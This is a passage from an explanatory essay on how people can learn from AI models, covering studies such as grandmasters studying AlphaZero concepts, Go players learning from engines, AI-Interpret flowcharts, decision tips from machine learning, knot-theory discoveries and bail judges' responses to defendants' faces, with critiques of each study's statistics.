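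A player with three concepts therefore looked at 12 puzzles in each phase, and a player with four looked at 16. The paper's total of 36 to 48 puzzles per grandmaster includes the first phase's puzzles twice, because the second phase repeated them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
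| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, and the pooled score rose by 22 percentage points. The fourth player's result is slightly uncertain. The table in the PNAS version lists a final score of 7 out of 15 puzzles, but the 44% final score in the preprint and the 6-point gain reported in the PNAS version both fit 7 out of 16. Using 7 out of 16 would change the pooled final score from 47% to 46%.

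A bigger problem is that the published standard error is too small. Schut and colleagues report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after studying, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right, since the players gained 11 puzzles over 13 concepts. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, and they could only change by whole puzzles, so the standard error must be at least about 0.32.

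With the published figures, the improvement is seven standard errors from zero, which would all but rule out chance. With the corrected figure, it is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero. That would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it might not be if the gains were more uneven than the calculation assumes. The calculation also treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, though they came from only four people.

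### A concept that one player learned

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero sends the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn to chase it away. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

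The pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king, so White has gained from this detour even though it seems to have achieved nothing. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players learn to avoid this exchange because a queen is usually valued at nine points and the other two pieces at six together. AlphaZero then continues developing its pieces. White is better in this position, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on its original square.

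In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Players normally leave such pawns in place to protect the king, but here the sacrifice opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but said that the plan behind it was "not natural".

Both puzzles involve a small preparatory move followed by an unconventional sacrifice for long-term gain. Strong players know each of these ideas but don't seem to have been in the habit of considering them together in positions like these, so the concept looks like a new combination of old ideas. The researchers thought the same of many of their concepts. They suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero is more flexible and gives less weight to material.

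The researchers concede that it isn't obvious why these positions form a single concept. They graphed how the concept's vector relates to vectors for known concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Those links fit the puzzles, but a player could hardly have worked out the concept from those two labels.

### Concepts that players did not learn

On five of the 13 concepts, the players did no better after studying, and on two of these they did worse. With four puzzles before and four after, solving one fewer may mean that the second set was harder. The researchers also mention overthinking. A grandmaster who has spent hours studying strange-looking solutions may reject an ordinary move even when it is correct.

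Another difficulty is that a player can follow and admire a solution without being able to find the next one. One grandmaster, after seeing AlphaZero's solution, called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The same was true of OpenAI's mathematical counterexamples. In chess, at least, the third phase of the experiment tests whether the grandmasters can find solutions themselves after seeing AlphaZero's.

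### What a comparison group would have shown

The researchers trained some student networks on concepts and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so they could separate the benefit of the concepts from the benefit of copying a stronger player. All four grandmasters studied concepts, with no control group, so their scores might have risen as much if they had spent the same time on other difficult positions from AlphaZero's games.

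After the second phase, for example, a player knows that the obvious move is often wrong. This alone could raise the player's score in the third phase, even if the player had learned nothing about the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level always look for surprising ideas, so they have less to gain from such a hint. That argument seems only partly convincing, because the players found AlphaZero's move in just a quarter of the first puzzles and so had plenty of room to improve.

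Using AlphaZero's move as the standard is also a problem, because a grandmaster who chose a different but equally good move would have scored nothing. Grandmasters could also have gained points by learning what kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to choose. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that this is usually worth learning, but the study would have been more convincing if an independent chess engine had evaluated each move. The researchers report no later test of whether the players remembered the concepts, and no evidence from their tournament games.

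The missing comparison matters most for interpretability. The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose and group the puzzles, but the grandmasters saw only positions and good continuations, which ordinary engines have long given chess players. If the same players would have learned just as much from puzzles chosen without looking inside AlphaZero, the interpretability work added nothing.

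A larger trial could settle this by dividing players into three groups that study for the same length of time and then attempt the same new puzzles. One group would study positions organized by concept vector. Another would study positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree, in no particular order. The third would use an ordinary engine however they liked.

Such a trial would need more players than there are world champions. Suppose half of the 22-point gain came from general practice, so one group scores 47% at the end and another 36%. The researchers would need about 310 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 12 puzzles per player, that means 26 players per group, and probably more, because answers from the same player tend to resemble each other. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they thought only people at the frontier of chess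 knowledge could learn concepts beyond it. Weaker players might need more than bare examples to learn these concepts.

Other researchers can't easily repeat the original study because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. They did publish the puzzles, and another team could apply the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

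Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used similar sparse vectors on a different kind of chess model, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They looked for six familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, at different depths in the network. Their probes recognised the concepts with up to about 85% accuracy near the input, but accuracy had usually dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. The study didn't test teaching people these concepts, so it can't confirm or refute the grandmasters' gains.

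Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model's processing becomes more alien in the layers closer to its decision. That would fit Olah's guess that the concepts of very capable models drift away from human ones. A more mundane explanation is that a network may discard its description of the board once it has extracted what it needs to choose a move. Probes would then fail in the late layers even if the model had used human concepts to reach its decision.

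The researchers also tested the model on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings are useless. A probe for well-placed knights was right 84% of the time in ordinary chess but only 72% of the time in Chess960. A concept vector found in one kind of position may therefore be less reliable in another, and a person who learned the concept from prototypes could have the same weakness.

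### What people learn from engines without looking inside

The game of Go provides the best evidence on what people learn from a superhuman program when they can't see its internals. Players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at one in 10,000.

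Later programs were stronger still. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, at an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the usual Elo formula, a person rated 3,900 would score less than one point in 1,000 games against it. Players still learned from a program that far ahead of them, though the gap might have made this impossible.

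*Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, describes a study of Go by Choi and colleagues. The quality of players' individual decisions stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine based on deep learning became available. Decision quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points above where it had been before the engine. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

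Players who improve after an engine is released might have improved for other reasons. The same review describes a natural experiment in which Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to the new technology with players in the Korean Army who did not. Only the players with access improved significantly. This is better evidence that the engine was responsible, although the army players may also have had less time to practise because of their military service.

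*Computers and chess masters* also describes a study by Shin and colleagues, which found that players made more novel moves after deep-learning engines arrived, and that greater novelty went together with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go* cites their finding that innovation in openings rose remarkably between 2018 and 2021. The association between novelty and better decisions doesn't prove that the novel moves caused the improvement. But the findings suggest that people can learn unfamiliar ideas from a program just by watching it play and asking it to evaluate positions.

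These results set a demanding standard for the chess method, because an engine user needs neither access to activations nor a research team to search them. The gain of two percentage points in Go is not directly comparable with the grandmasters' 22. The Go figure describes decisions across real games, most of which strong players already got right, whereas the chess figure is based on how often the grandmasters' answers matched AlphaZero's on a few puzzles that the researchers had picked for their novelty. To justify the extra effort, concept extraction would have to teach players faster than an engine does, or teach them something that engine users miss.

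It might do so by helping people find positions worth studying. A player using an engine has to choose which positions to ask about, and will probably choose ones that already seem interesting by human standards. A search through activations isn't biased towards such positions. Schut and colleagues make this reasonable argument for their method, but neither their experiment nor the research on Go tests it.

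### A change in style that began before AlphaGo

A change in style, like better decisions, can show that people have learned from machines. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured what they call strategic tension, the degree to which the fate of one part of the board depends on the others.

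To calculate the tension, they divided each position into groups of connected stones and areas that both sides could still win. They then used the engine KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and areas shifted together. Repeating this many times gave them a network in which parts of the board that depended more on each other had stronger links. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, a number that grows when many parts are strongly connected at once. It equals 1 for two groups joined by a link of strength 1, and 2 for three groups all joined to one another by such links.

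Tension in professional games was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began rising after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the later surge to AlphaGo. The earlier rise can't have the same cause, because it began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They note that it coincided with the first successful programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. Players may have learned from these programs, but the timing alone doesn't rule out an unrelated change in professional Go.

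Someone who compared only the years before and after 2016 would therefore credit AlphaGo with a trend that had already begun. This objection applies less to Choi and colleagues' finding, because decision quality stayed flat until 2017. The two measures track different things, so they can change at different times. Players may have begun to accept more complicated positions around 2008 without handling them any better until they had a strong engine to study with.

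High tension alone isn't a sign of skill. Random play produces the highest tension for most of the game, and beginners' games have more of it than masters' games because beginners leave weak groups all over the board. Cerioli and colleagues distinguish the tension in skilled play from the tension in beginners' play by measuring how far apart successive moves are and how often stones are captured. By these measures, modern professionals resemble the engines more than they resemble beginners. But professionals make more mistakes as fights accumulate late in the middle game, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals therefore seem to have learned to enter complicated positions more readily than to play them well.

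### Convergence on the same moves

Learning from the same AI can make people play more alike. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that ran human Go games from the past 300 years through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Players' moves matched the program's more and more often over that period, with a steep rise from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. Other researchers have suggested a similar trend in chess. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier work on board games in which exposure to AI led players to converge on fewer patterns, and another study in which professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then stabilised.

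This is consistent with the finding that players became more innovative. The first professional to adopt the opening an engine rates highest plays something that no earlier human game contains. Once hundreds of others have adopted it, their games are still new compared with those of 2015, but similar to each other.

Some of this convergence is progress. If one move is best, good players should agree on it, and the slow increase in agreement before 2017 can't come from copying AlphaZero, which didn't exist yet. The steep increase afterwards is more ambiguous, because players can memorise an engine's choice without understanding it. Such a player will match the engine in familiar positions but won't know how to continue once an opponent plays something unfamiliar.

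The third phase of the grandmasters' study used unseen puzzles, which guard against memorisation better than counting how often people and programs agree. But they do not prevent convergence. If every leading player studied the same few concepts from the same network, they would all come to favour the same plans and share any mistakes AlphaZero had made.

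## Turning what a model has learned into rules people can follow

The grandmasters had to infer AlphaZero's concepts from examples, and no short label described those concepts well. Other strategies are simple enough to write down. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) introduced AI-Interpret, which searches for a short rule that describes a program's decisions and that people can follow as a flowchart.

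AI-Interpret describes a policy, a strategy that picks an action for every situation. Programs often learn policies through reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. AI-Interpret works from a record of the policy's decisions, so the policy could come from a neural network, a table of numbers or a person. It counts as interpretability only in a broad sense, because it explains what a policy does without examining a network's activations.

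### From a policy to a flowchart

The policies in this research are strategies for gathering information before a choice. Someone planning a road trip could look up the hotels in every town, but that takes time. A good strategy picks out the few facts worth checking and stops once further checking would cost more than it gains:

net benefit = expected value of the final choice − cost of reaching it

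To study this, Skirzyński and colleagues used a game in which a player guides a monkey up a tree. The tree has three branches, each with a lower node and a middle node before it forks into two top nodes, for a total of 12 nodes and six paths. Every node hides a gain or a loss, which the player can reveal by clicking the node and losing 1 point. Even in a tree this small, the player's knowledge can be in more than 16 million states, so no player could use a list of the best click for each.

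The researchers first computed the optimal policy. Their approach is designed for reinforcement learning, but this game was small enough to solve by dynamic programming, an exact method that involves no neural network. They then ran the policy 64 times and recorded its clicks. AI-Interpret describes each click by the answers to thousands of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the node is on the top level, and clusters clicks with similar answers.

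AI-Interpret then uses program induction to search for a short logical rule that allows the clicks the policy made and excludes those it rated worse. It simulates each candidate rule and accepts one whose score is at least about 70% of the policy's. If no rule is good enough, it discards the cluster that is hardest to describe and tries again with the rest.

Being able to leave out awkward cases is essential to AI-Interpret. It found a rule in all 120 of its test runs, while the older induction method it builds on, which has to account for every recorded decision, found a rule in 26 runs. The researchers then turned the rules into flowcharts by hand and revised the wording after pilot studies.

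### One tree with and without the flowchart

In one version of the game, the lower nodes are worth −4, −2, 2 or 4 points, the middle nodes −8, −4, 4 or 8, and the top nodes −48, −24, 24 or 48. All four values are equally likely. Suppose that the tree looks like this:

| Branch | Lower node | Middle node | First top node | Second top node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 8 | −24 | −48 |
| Centre | −2 | 4 | 24 | −48 |
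| Right | −4 | −8 | 48 | −24 |

A short-sighted player checks the three lower nodes, pays 3 points, and sends the monkey left because 4 is the best value in view. If the monkey then takes the first top node, the result is

4 + 8 − 24 − 3 = −15

The best of three lower nodes is worth 2.6 points on average, so someone who checks all three should expect to lose more points than the information gains them.

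The flowchart for this version amounts to checking top nodes until one shows 48, then stopping and taking that path. Going from left to right, the player finds the 48 on the fifth click, and the result is

−4 − 8 + 48 − 5 = 31

The rule works because in 82% of trees (1 − 0.75⁶) at least one of the six top nodes has a hidden value of 48, and nothing lower down can make up for missing it.

### Four experiments with the flowcharts

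Most people plan better than this imaginary short-sighted player. In three experiments, each using a different version of the game, Skirzyński and colleagues randomly assigned online participants to play ten rounds with or without a flowchart. The researchers scored participants by the rewards they had revealed on their best path, minus the cost of their clicks, so that luck in what the unopened nodes contained didn't affect the score.

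| Where rewards vary most | Participants without / with flowchart | Median score without | Median score with | Optimal policy | Chance that flowchart user scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top level | 78 / 79 | 33.25 | 36.80 | 39.97 | 66% |
| Lowest level | 70 / 76 | 22.85 | 24.45 | 30.14 | 55% |
| Same on all levels | 60 / 59 | 4.00 | 6.20 | 9.33 | 69% |

The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, gives the chance that a random participant with the flowchart outscored a random participant without it. A figure of 50% would mean no difference. The flowcharts helped significantly in the first and third experiments. In the second, the difference could easily have been due to chance, probably because people already tend to check the nearest rewards first, which is the right approach in that experiment.

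However, the researchers paid the unaided players for their scores and those with the flowchart for following it. The results therefore show that people can follow these rules and that doing so improves their scores, but not that people would choose to follow them.

A fourth experiment compared flowcharts (214 participants) with performance feedback (226 participants) in all three versions of the game. After the first move of each round, players in the feedback group learned whether they had chosen the best direction, and they had to wait after a mistake, with longer delays for bigger mistakes. The median score was 20.10 with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback. The flowcharts' advantage lasted through all ten rounds, though again it did not appear in the version where people's intuitions were already good.

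Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that flowcharts improve decisions more than conventional training does. But the flowchart stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment compared people using an aid with people still in training. It measured what Salomon called an effect "with" a tool, and didn't test whether any effect "of" the tool would remain once the flowchart was removed. The feedback was also a weak way to teach, since it showed players which way they should have moved but not which nodes they should have checked.

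### Instructions instead of flowcharts

A player using one of these flowcharts has to think of a node and then work through the questions to find out whether to click it. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues suspected that people would prefer a list of steps (*Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, 2022). They gave 21 people a flowchart and 21 people handwritten instructions for the same strategy. The instructions group followed the strategy in 85% of their clicks and took 21 seconds per round, compared with 69% and 32 seconds for the flowchart group.

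The team then wrote an algorithm that converts AI-Interpret's rules into steps, and tested those steps on two more lifelike tasks. In one, 109 participants planned a road trip in which hotel prices varied most in the final cities. In the other, the same people chose among three mortgages whose later interest rates mattered most. About half of them saw instructions to check the most distant hotels first in the road trip task and the longest-term rates first in the mortgage task.

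People with the instructions chose the cheapest mortgage 81% of the time, compared with 47% for people without them and 33% expected from guessing. On the road trip task, people with the instructions scored 276 on average, and people without them scored 237. A randomly chosen person with the instructions had a 78% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen person without them on the mortgage task, and a 66% chance on the road trip task.

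This time the researchers paid everyone for results and presented the instructions as advice that people could ignore, so the experiment is a better guide to what people would do by choice. Becker and colleagues admit they can't tell whether participants understood the strategy or merely complied with it, and they didn't test anyone after taking the instructions away.

### A single tip

Even a short list of steps may be more than a busy worker wants. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, reduced the advice to one sentence. Their algorithm compares records of people's decisions with a learned policy and looks for the tip that would help most. It scores each tip by adding up, over all the recorded decisions,

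Q(s, action under the tip) − Q(s, action the person took)

Q(s, a) is the expected result of taking action a in situation s and playing optimally afterwards. Suppose one tip changes 50 decisions and saves 0.1 time steps on each, while another changes 10 and saves 2 steps on each. The totals are 5 and 20, so the algorithm selects the second, although people fail to follow the first more often. Adding up the savings this way assumes that people who adopt a tip still meet roughly the same situations as before.

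Participants managed a virtual kitchen, assigning a chef, a sous-chef and a server to chop, cook and plate four burgers as quickly as possible. The researchers randomly gave each participant no tip, the algorithm's tip, the tip that experienced players had most often recommended, or a tip from a simpler algorithm that looks for frequent departures from the optimal policy.

With a full staff (1,317 participants), the algorithm's tip was that the chef should never plate. People who saw this tip finished their last round in 22.5 steps on average, and the minimum was 20. Of those people, 35% played optimally, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

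A further 1,011 participants played two rounds with a full staff and then four without the chef. The new tip was that the server should cook twice. By the last round, 19% of those who saw it played optimally, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else. Players without a tip needed four rounds to reach the level that the tip group reached in its first. Experienced players had correctly recommended that the server cook, but only once. The simpler algorithm's tip made people play worse. It was part of the optimal policy but concerned plating at the end of the game, when little time was left to save.

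The published significance tests may overstate how certain these differences are. Their degrees of freedom, which depend on how many people are compared, match the size of one group instead of two. This suggests the tests were calculated as if the tip group's average were known exactly. Accounting for the uncertainty in that average would shrink the test statistics by roughly 30%. The gains over having no tip would still be significant, but the advantage over the experienced players' tip in the kitchen without a chef would become borderline.

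### Resistance to rules that look wrong

The server cooks slowly, and participants had just spent two rounds learning not to have them cook. Many ignored the tip at first. One wrote afterwards that "it seemed counter intuitive since they're slow", but tried it after running into trouble and did better. The share of people following the tip more than doubled over the four rounds, but stayed below the share who followed the more intuitive advice to have the server cook once. That advice added little, since people who saw no tip did what it recommended about as often as those who saw it.

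This is a problem for anyone who wants to pass on knowledge that only a machine has. People are most likely to reject the tips they wouldn't have thought of, which are also the ones that could teach them the most. Bastani and colleagues found that to accept a tip, people had to understand it and also believe it would work, and that this belief came from trying it. Players of the kitchen game had four attempts with little at stake, but a doctor who doubts a rule about lung scans may never give it a fair trial, and her doubts will sometimes be justified.

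Participants who accepted the tip were also more likely than the others to have the server chop once, a part of the optimal policy that nobody had shown them. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that people combined the tip with their own experience. Some of this difference may have followed automatically from the tip, because once the server is cooking, there are fewer sensible ways to arrange the remaining tasks. The tip also stayed on the screen, so the study can't show whether people would have kept their gains without it.

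### Whether people keep a strategy

The best evidence on retention comes from an experiment that used demonstrations instead of rules. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to choose ten moves through networks of rewards. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. Only one of 600 people in groups without machines discovered it.

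Another 15 groups each began with five people and three programs that had learned the strategy through reinforcement learning. Four more generations followed, each with eight people and no programs. Each newcomer saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, copied that player's moves, and then played new networks alone. In nine of the 15 groups, at least some people in every later generation used the strategy, while in the other six it died out.

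In these groups, the first generation to learn from the programs scored about 405 points more than its counterpart in the groups without machines. The lead had shrunk by the final generation, but it was still about 229 points. Between 30% and 50% of the learners in each generation could describe the strategy in writing, although they never saw anyone else's description.

So people can learn a counter-intuitive strategy from a machine, use it on new problems and teach it to others without anyone extracting a rule. This raises the same doubt about flowcharts and tips that Go engines raised about concept vectors. None of these experiments compared people given a written rule with people shown demonstrations of the same policy, so they can't show that writing the rule down adds anything. A written rule might well save time or help people recognise when the strategy applies.

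### The price of simplicity

A rule that people can remember will usually perform worse than the policy it summarises. In the version of the monkey game with the largest rewards at the top, a player who followed the flowchart's rule perfectly would earn 39.17 points, or 98% of the optimal score. In the version where rewards vary equally on all levels, the rule is more complicated but would earn only 7.03 points out of 9.33, or 75%.

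The players' scores show where the rest of the potential gain went. In the equal-variation game, unaided players fell 5.33 points short of the optimal policy:

5.33 = 2.30 (lost in simplifying) + 0.83 (lost in following the rule) + 2.20 (gained)

In the game with large rewards at the top, the same calculation gives

6.72 = 0.80 (lost in simplifying) + 2.37 (lost in following the rule) + 3.55 (gained)

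These sums are approximate because they mix the policies' average scores with the players' medians. They suggest that a more detailed rule might help in the first case, but that making the existing rule easier or more attractive to follow would be better in the second.

A rule can also perform well without explaining the whole policy. Across the test problems, AI-Interpret based its final rules on an average of 59% of the recorded decisions and discarded the rest. That is acceptable for someone who only wants to play better. But a safety check that relies on these rules can miss behavior they leave out, especially rare and peculiar decisions, which AI-Interpret discards first.

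The trade-off between predicting well and being easy to understand may not be fixed. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 existing kinds of predictive model on 65 datasets. It also tested how many of 157 questions about a model's behaviour a language model could answer from a printed description of that model. The language model answered 17% of the questions correctly for the best predictor, a neural network called TabPFN, and 69% for ordinary linear regression, which predicted much less well. AI coding agents then invented new kinds of model over many rounds. One of these predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, and the language model answered 71% of the questions about it correctly.

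The reader in these tests was GPT-4o, and Singh and colleagues were explicitly designing models for AI agents to read. A person may not be able to follow a description that a language model can work through line by line, so the result shows only that some apparent trade-offs come from the models people happen to have invented.

### From games to real work

Every task in these experiments had a known goal and scoring method. Becker and colleagues designed their mortgages so that the one with falling interest rates was always cheapest. A real borrower might sell the house after six years, and the advice to look at the longest-term rates first could be wrong. To produce a flowchart for ordering hospital tests, researchers would have to assign numbers to the harm of a missed clot, an hour's delay and an unnecessary scan. If those numbers were wrong, AI-Interpret would build the mistake into a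 clear and persuasive rule.

Size is another obstacle. In 2021, Skirzyński and colleagues reported that standard methods for finding optimal planning strategies failed on problems with more than 20 to 30 nodes, though newer methods could handle thousands. Someone also has to supply the vocabulary AI-Interpret uses to write its rules, so a flowchart can't include the faint texture in the doctor's scans unless one of the available questions refers to it.

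Bastani and colleagues suggest learning a policy from the records of the best human workers, which avoids the need for an optimal one. They cite a study by Song and colleagues, in which doctors cut delays by learning from faster colleagues to order laboratory tests early. That rule is simple, useful and hard to discover alone, like the kitchen tips. But a policy learned from expert doctors would mostly spread what some people already know rather than add to human knowledge.

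Real conditions also change. Keeping the server away from the stove made sense until the chef left, and then the habit held people back. People following a flowchart or tip that gives no reason will find it hard to notice such a change. Skirzyński and colleagues hoped that flowcharts would help people apply a strategy to everyday decisions, because flowcharts state the strategy in general terms. To test that, researchers would have to take the flowchart away, alter the task, and see whether people adapted the rule or kept following it unchanged.

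## Reading scientific models for new hypotheses

AI-Interpret can only write rules in a vocabulary that someone supplies. Scientists often have the opposite problem. A model predicts something that experts can't, and they want to know what it has picked up on. Of everything researchers do with models today, this comes closest to microscope AI. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict something that experts cannot predict or explain.
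2. Find out what the model relies on.
3. State this as a hypothesis that people can apply without the model.
4. Test the hypothesis on fresh data, by experiment or by proof.

Suppose that the doctor's model predicts which patients will later develop a clot, and that researchers trace its predictions to the faint texture. They have learned what the model relies on, but not whether patients whose scans show the texture are more likely to develop clots. To test that hypothesis, radiologists at another hospital could rate old scans for the texture without knowing which patients developed clots. If the patients with the texture had developed clots more often, that would support the hypothesis.

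Some projects get stuck at the second step. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a study by Pierson and colleagues in which an algorithm predicted knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays evidently show defects that medicine doesn't yet understand, but the researchers could not isolate them.

### A theorem about knots

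A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Its geometric properties describe the shape of the space around the loop. Its algebraic properties include the signature, a whole number that mathematicians can calculate easily even for large knots. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered link between these two kinds of properties.

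Researchers trained a small neural network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric measurements. It predicted the signature correctly for 78% of the knots it had not trained on, compared with a baseline of 25%. This suggested that the measurements and the signature were related, although no one yet knew how.

To find the link, the team used attribution, which estimates how much each input matters to a model's output. For each measurement xᵢ they calculated

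rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

L is the network's error on a knot, and the derivative measures how much that error changes when the measurement changes slightly. Computing it requires access to the network, but the result doesn't show what any layer represents. The real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ stood out, as did another number, λ. All three describe the shape of the space close to the knot. A second network that received only these three did as well as the first.

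The mathematicians had to work out for themselves how the numbers fitted together. They defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part, so if λ = 8 and μ = 1 + i, then λ/μ = 4 − 4i and the slope is 4. The signature is roughly half the slope, so about 2 here. A linear model that used only the slope was also right 78% of the time, so the slope contained all the information about the signature that the network had extracted from the geometry.

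A researcher using ordinary statistics might have missed this. If λ stays at 8 but μ is −1 + i, the slope becomes −4, so the same λ goes with a positive signature in one knot and a negative one in another. Someone who checked each measurement separately could have dismissed λ. A neural network can use such combinations without being told to look for them. The attribution step was probably easier to replace than the network. Davies and colleagues list other ways to find the important inputs, such as adding measurements to a model one at a time and keeping those that help.

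The team's first conjecture was that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot K (a class that includes most knots) satisfies

|2 × signature(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ × volume(K) + c₂

It agreed with several large datasets. The team had generated about 2.7 million knots, some from a standard census and some at random. They then built unusual knots from braids in order to break the conjecture, and succeeded. Their amended version, which they proved, is

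|2 × signature(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × volume(K) × r(K)⁻³

Here r is the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. When r halves, the permitted gap grows eightfold. Attribution had also ranked this quantity fairly high, so attribution helped with the repair as well as the original idea.

Davies and colleagues used the same approach on a 40-year-old conjecture about permutations, the ways of reordering a list. Each pair of permutations has an associated polynomial, and the conjecture is that mathematicians can calculate it from a diagram of arrows without the arrows' labels. A network predicted the polynomials reasonably well from unlabelled diagrams. The researchers then used attribution to find the parts of each diagram that mattered most to its predictions. When they restored the labels, one type of arrow was unusually common in those parts.

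This led them to find a way of splitting every diagram into two pieces, and to prove that the polynomial can be calculated from those pieces. But the proof uses the labels to choose the split. To settle the original conjecture, they would also have to prove that any split of this kind works. They checked about three million diagrams by computer and found no exceptions, but as with the knots, this isn't proof. Attribution probably helped more here than it did with the knots, because the largest diagrams have about 360,000 points, too many for anyone to find the pattern by eye.

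### What judges respond to in a face

Hypotheses about people cannot be proved. Ludwig and Mullainathan studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at home. By law, judges should base this decision on the risk that a defendant will flee or commit another offence.

The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from each defendant's charge, criminal record, age, gender and mug shot. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen jailed defendant above a randomly chosen released one. Guessing would give 0.5. The full model reached 0.780, and a model that used only the mug shot reached 0.625. By this measure, the face accounted for

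(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 45%

of what the full model could predict. Another standard measure, R², put the share at 27%. The model predicts what judges do, and Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that they are not claiming a face reveals how a defendant will behave.

Demographics, skin tone, four facial traits from earlier psychology and people's guesses about whom a judge would jail together explained only 22% of the variation in the mug-shot model's predictions. The rest came from a pattern in the pixels that nobody had named, so judges were probably responding to more than the factors researchers already knew about.

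To identify a facial feature that affected judges, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a network that generates faces. They morphed a mug shot to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail as much as possible, while changing as little else as they could. Comparing real mug shots would have worked poorly. If faces varied in 20 yes-or-no features and only one affected judges, two random faces would differ on about ten, so an observer would have many wrong answers to choose from.

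The researchers showed pairs of morphed faces to online participants, who guessed which face the model rated more likely to be jailed and then learned whether they were right. Their accuracy started a little above 50% and rose to nearly 70%. When asked to describe the difference, many participants said that one face looked better groomed. The researchers then made new morphs that held grooming constant, and this time the answer was that one face was heavier or rounder.

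The researchers did not name the features themselves because they might have projected their own ideas onto the morphs, as people do with inkblots. Separate participants rated real mug shots for the new features, and their ratings correlated with the model's predictions and with the judges' decisions. The best-groomed quarter of defendants were detained 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and those with the heaviest faces were detained 7 points less often than those with the least heavy faces. For comparison, detention rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by 4.8 points.

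Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases and did not touch them until the journal had accepted their paper. The main results were similar in these cases. This is good protection against chance findings and against the temptation to try many analyses and report the best. But the cases came from the same county and roughly the same years as the rest of the data, so they can't show whether judges elsewhere respond the same way.

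They also can't show that grooming causes the decisions. In a separate experiment, participants playing the role of judge saw criminal records with randomly morphed faces and were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. This is evidence that the faces affected the participants' decisions, but the participants weren't judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave the question open for real courtrooms.

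Judges might still have a reason to use appearance if it signalled risk. The researchers estimated that the mug-shot score would justify the weight judges gave it only if it were nearly twice as strongly related to rearrest as it was among released defendants. They tentatively concluded that the judges were making a mistake, though nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released. If they are right, a judge could use the finding to check her own decisions without consulting the model.

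Someone would have had to suggest grooming as a variable before a regression could test it. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who see these decisions all the time, did not recognise the features. So the model and the morphs appear to have added something to both statistics and expertise. But the method depends on participants finding words for what they see, so it would be less useful for a texture that no radiologist has a word for. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that it can't produce a wholly new concept.

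### Hypotheses from text

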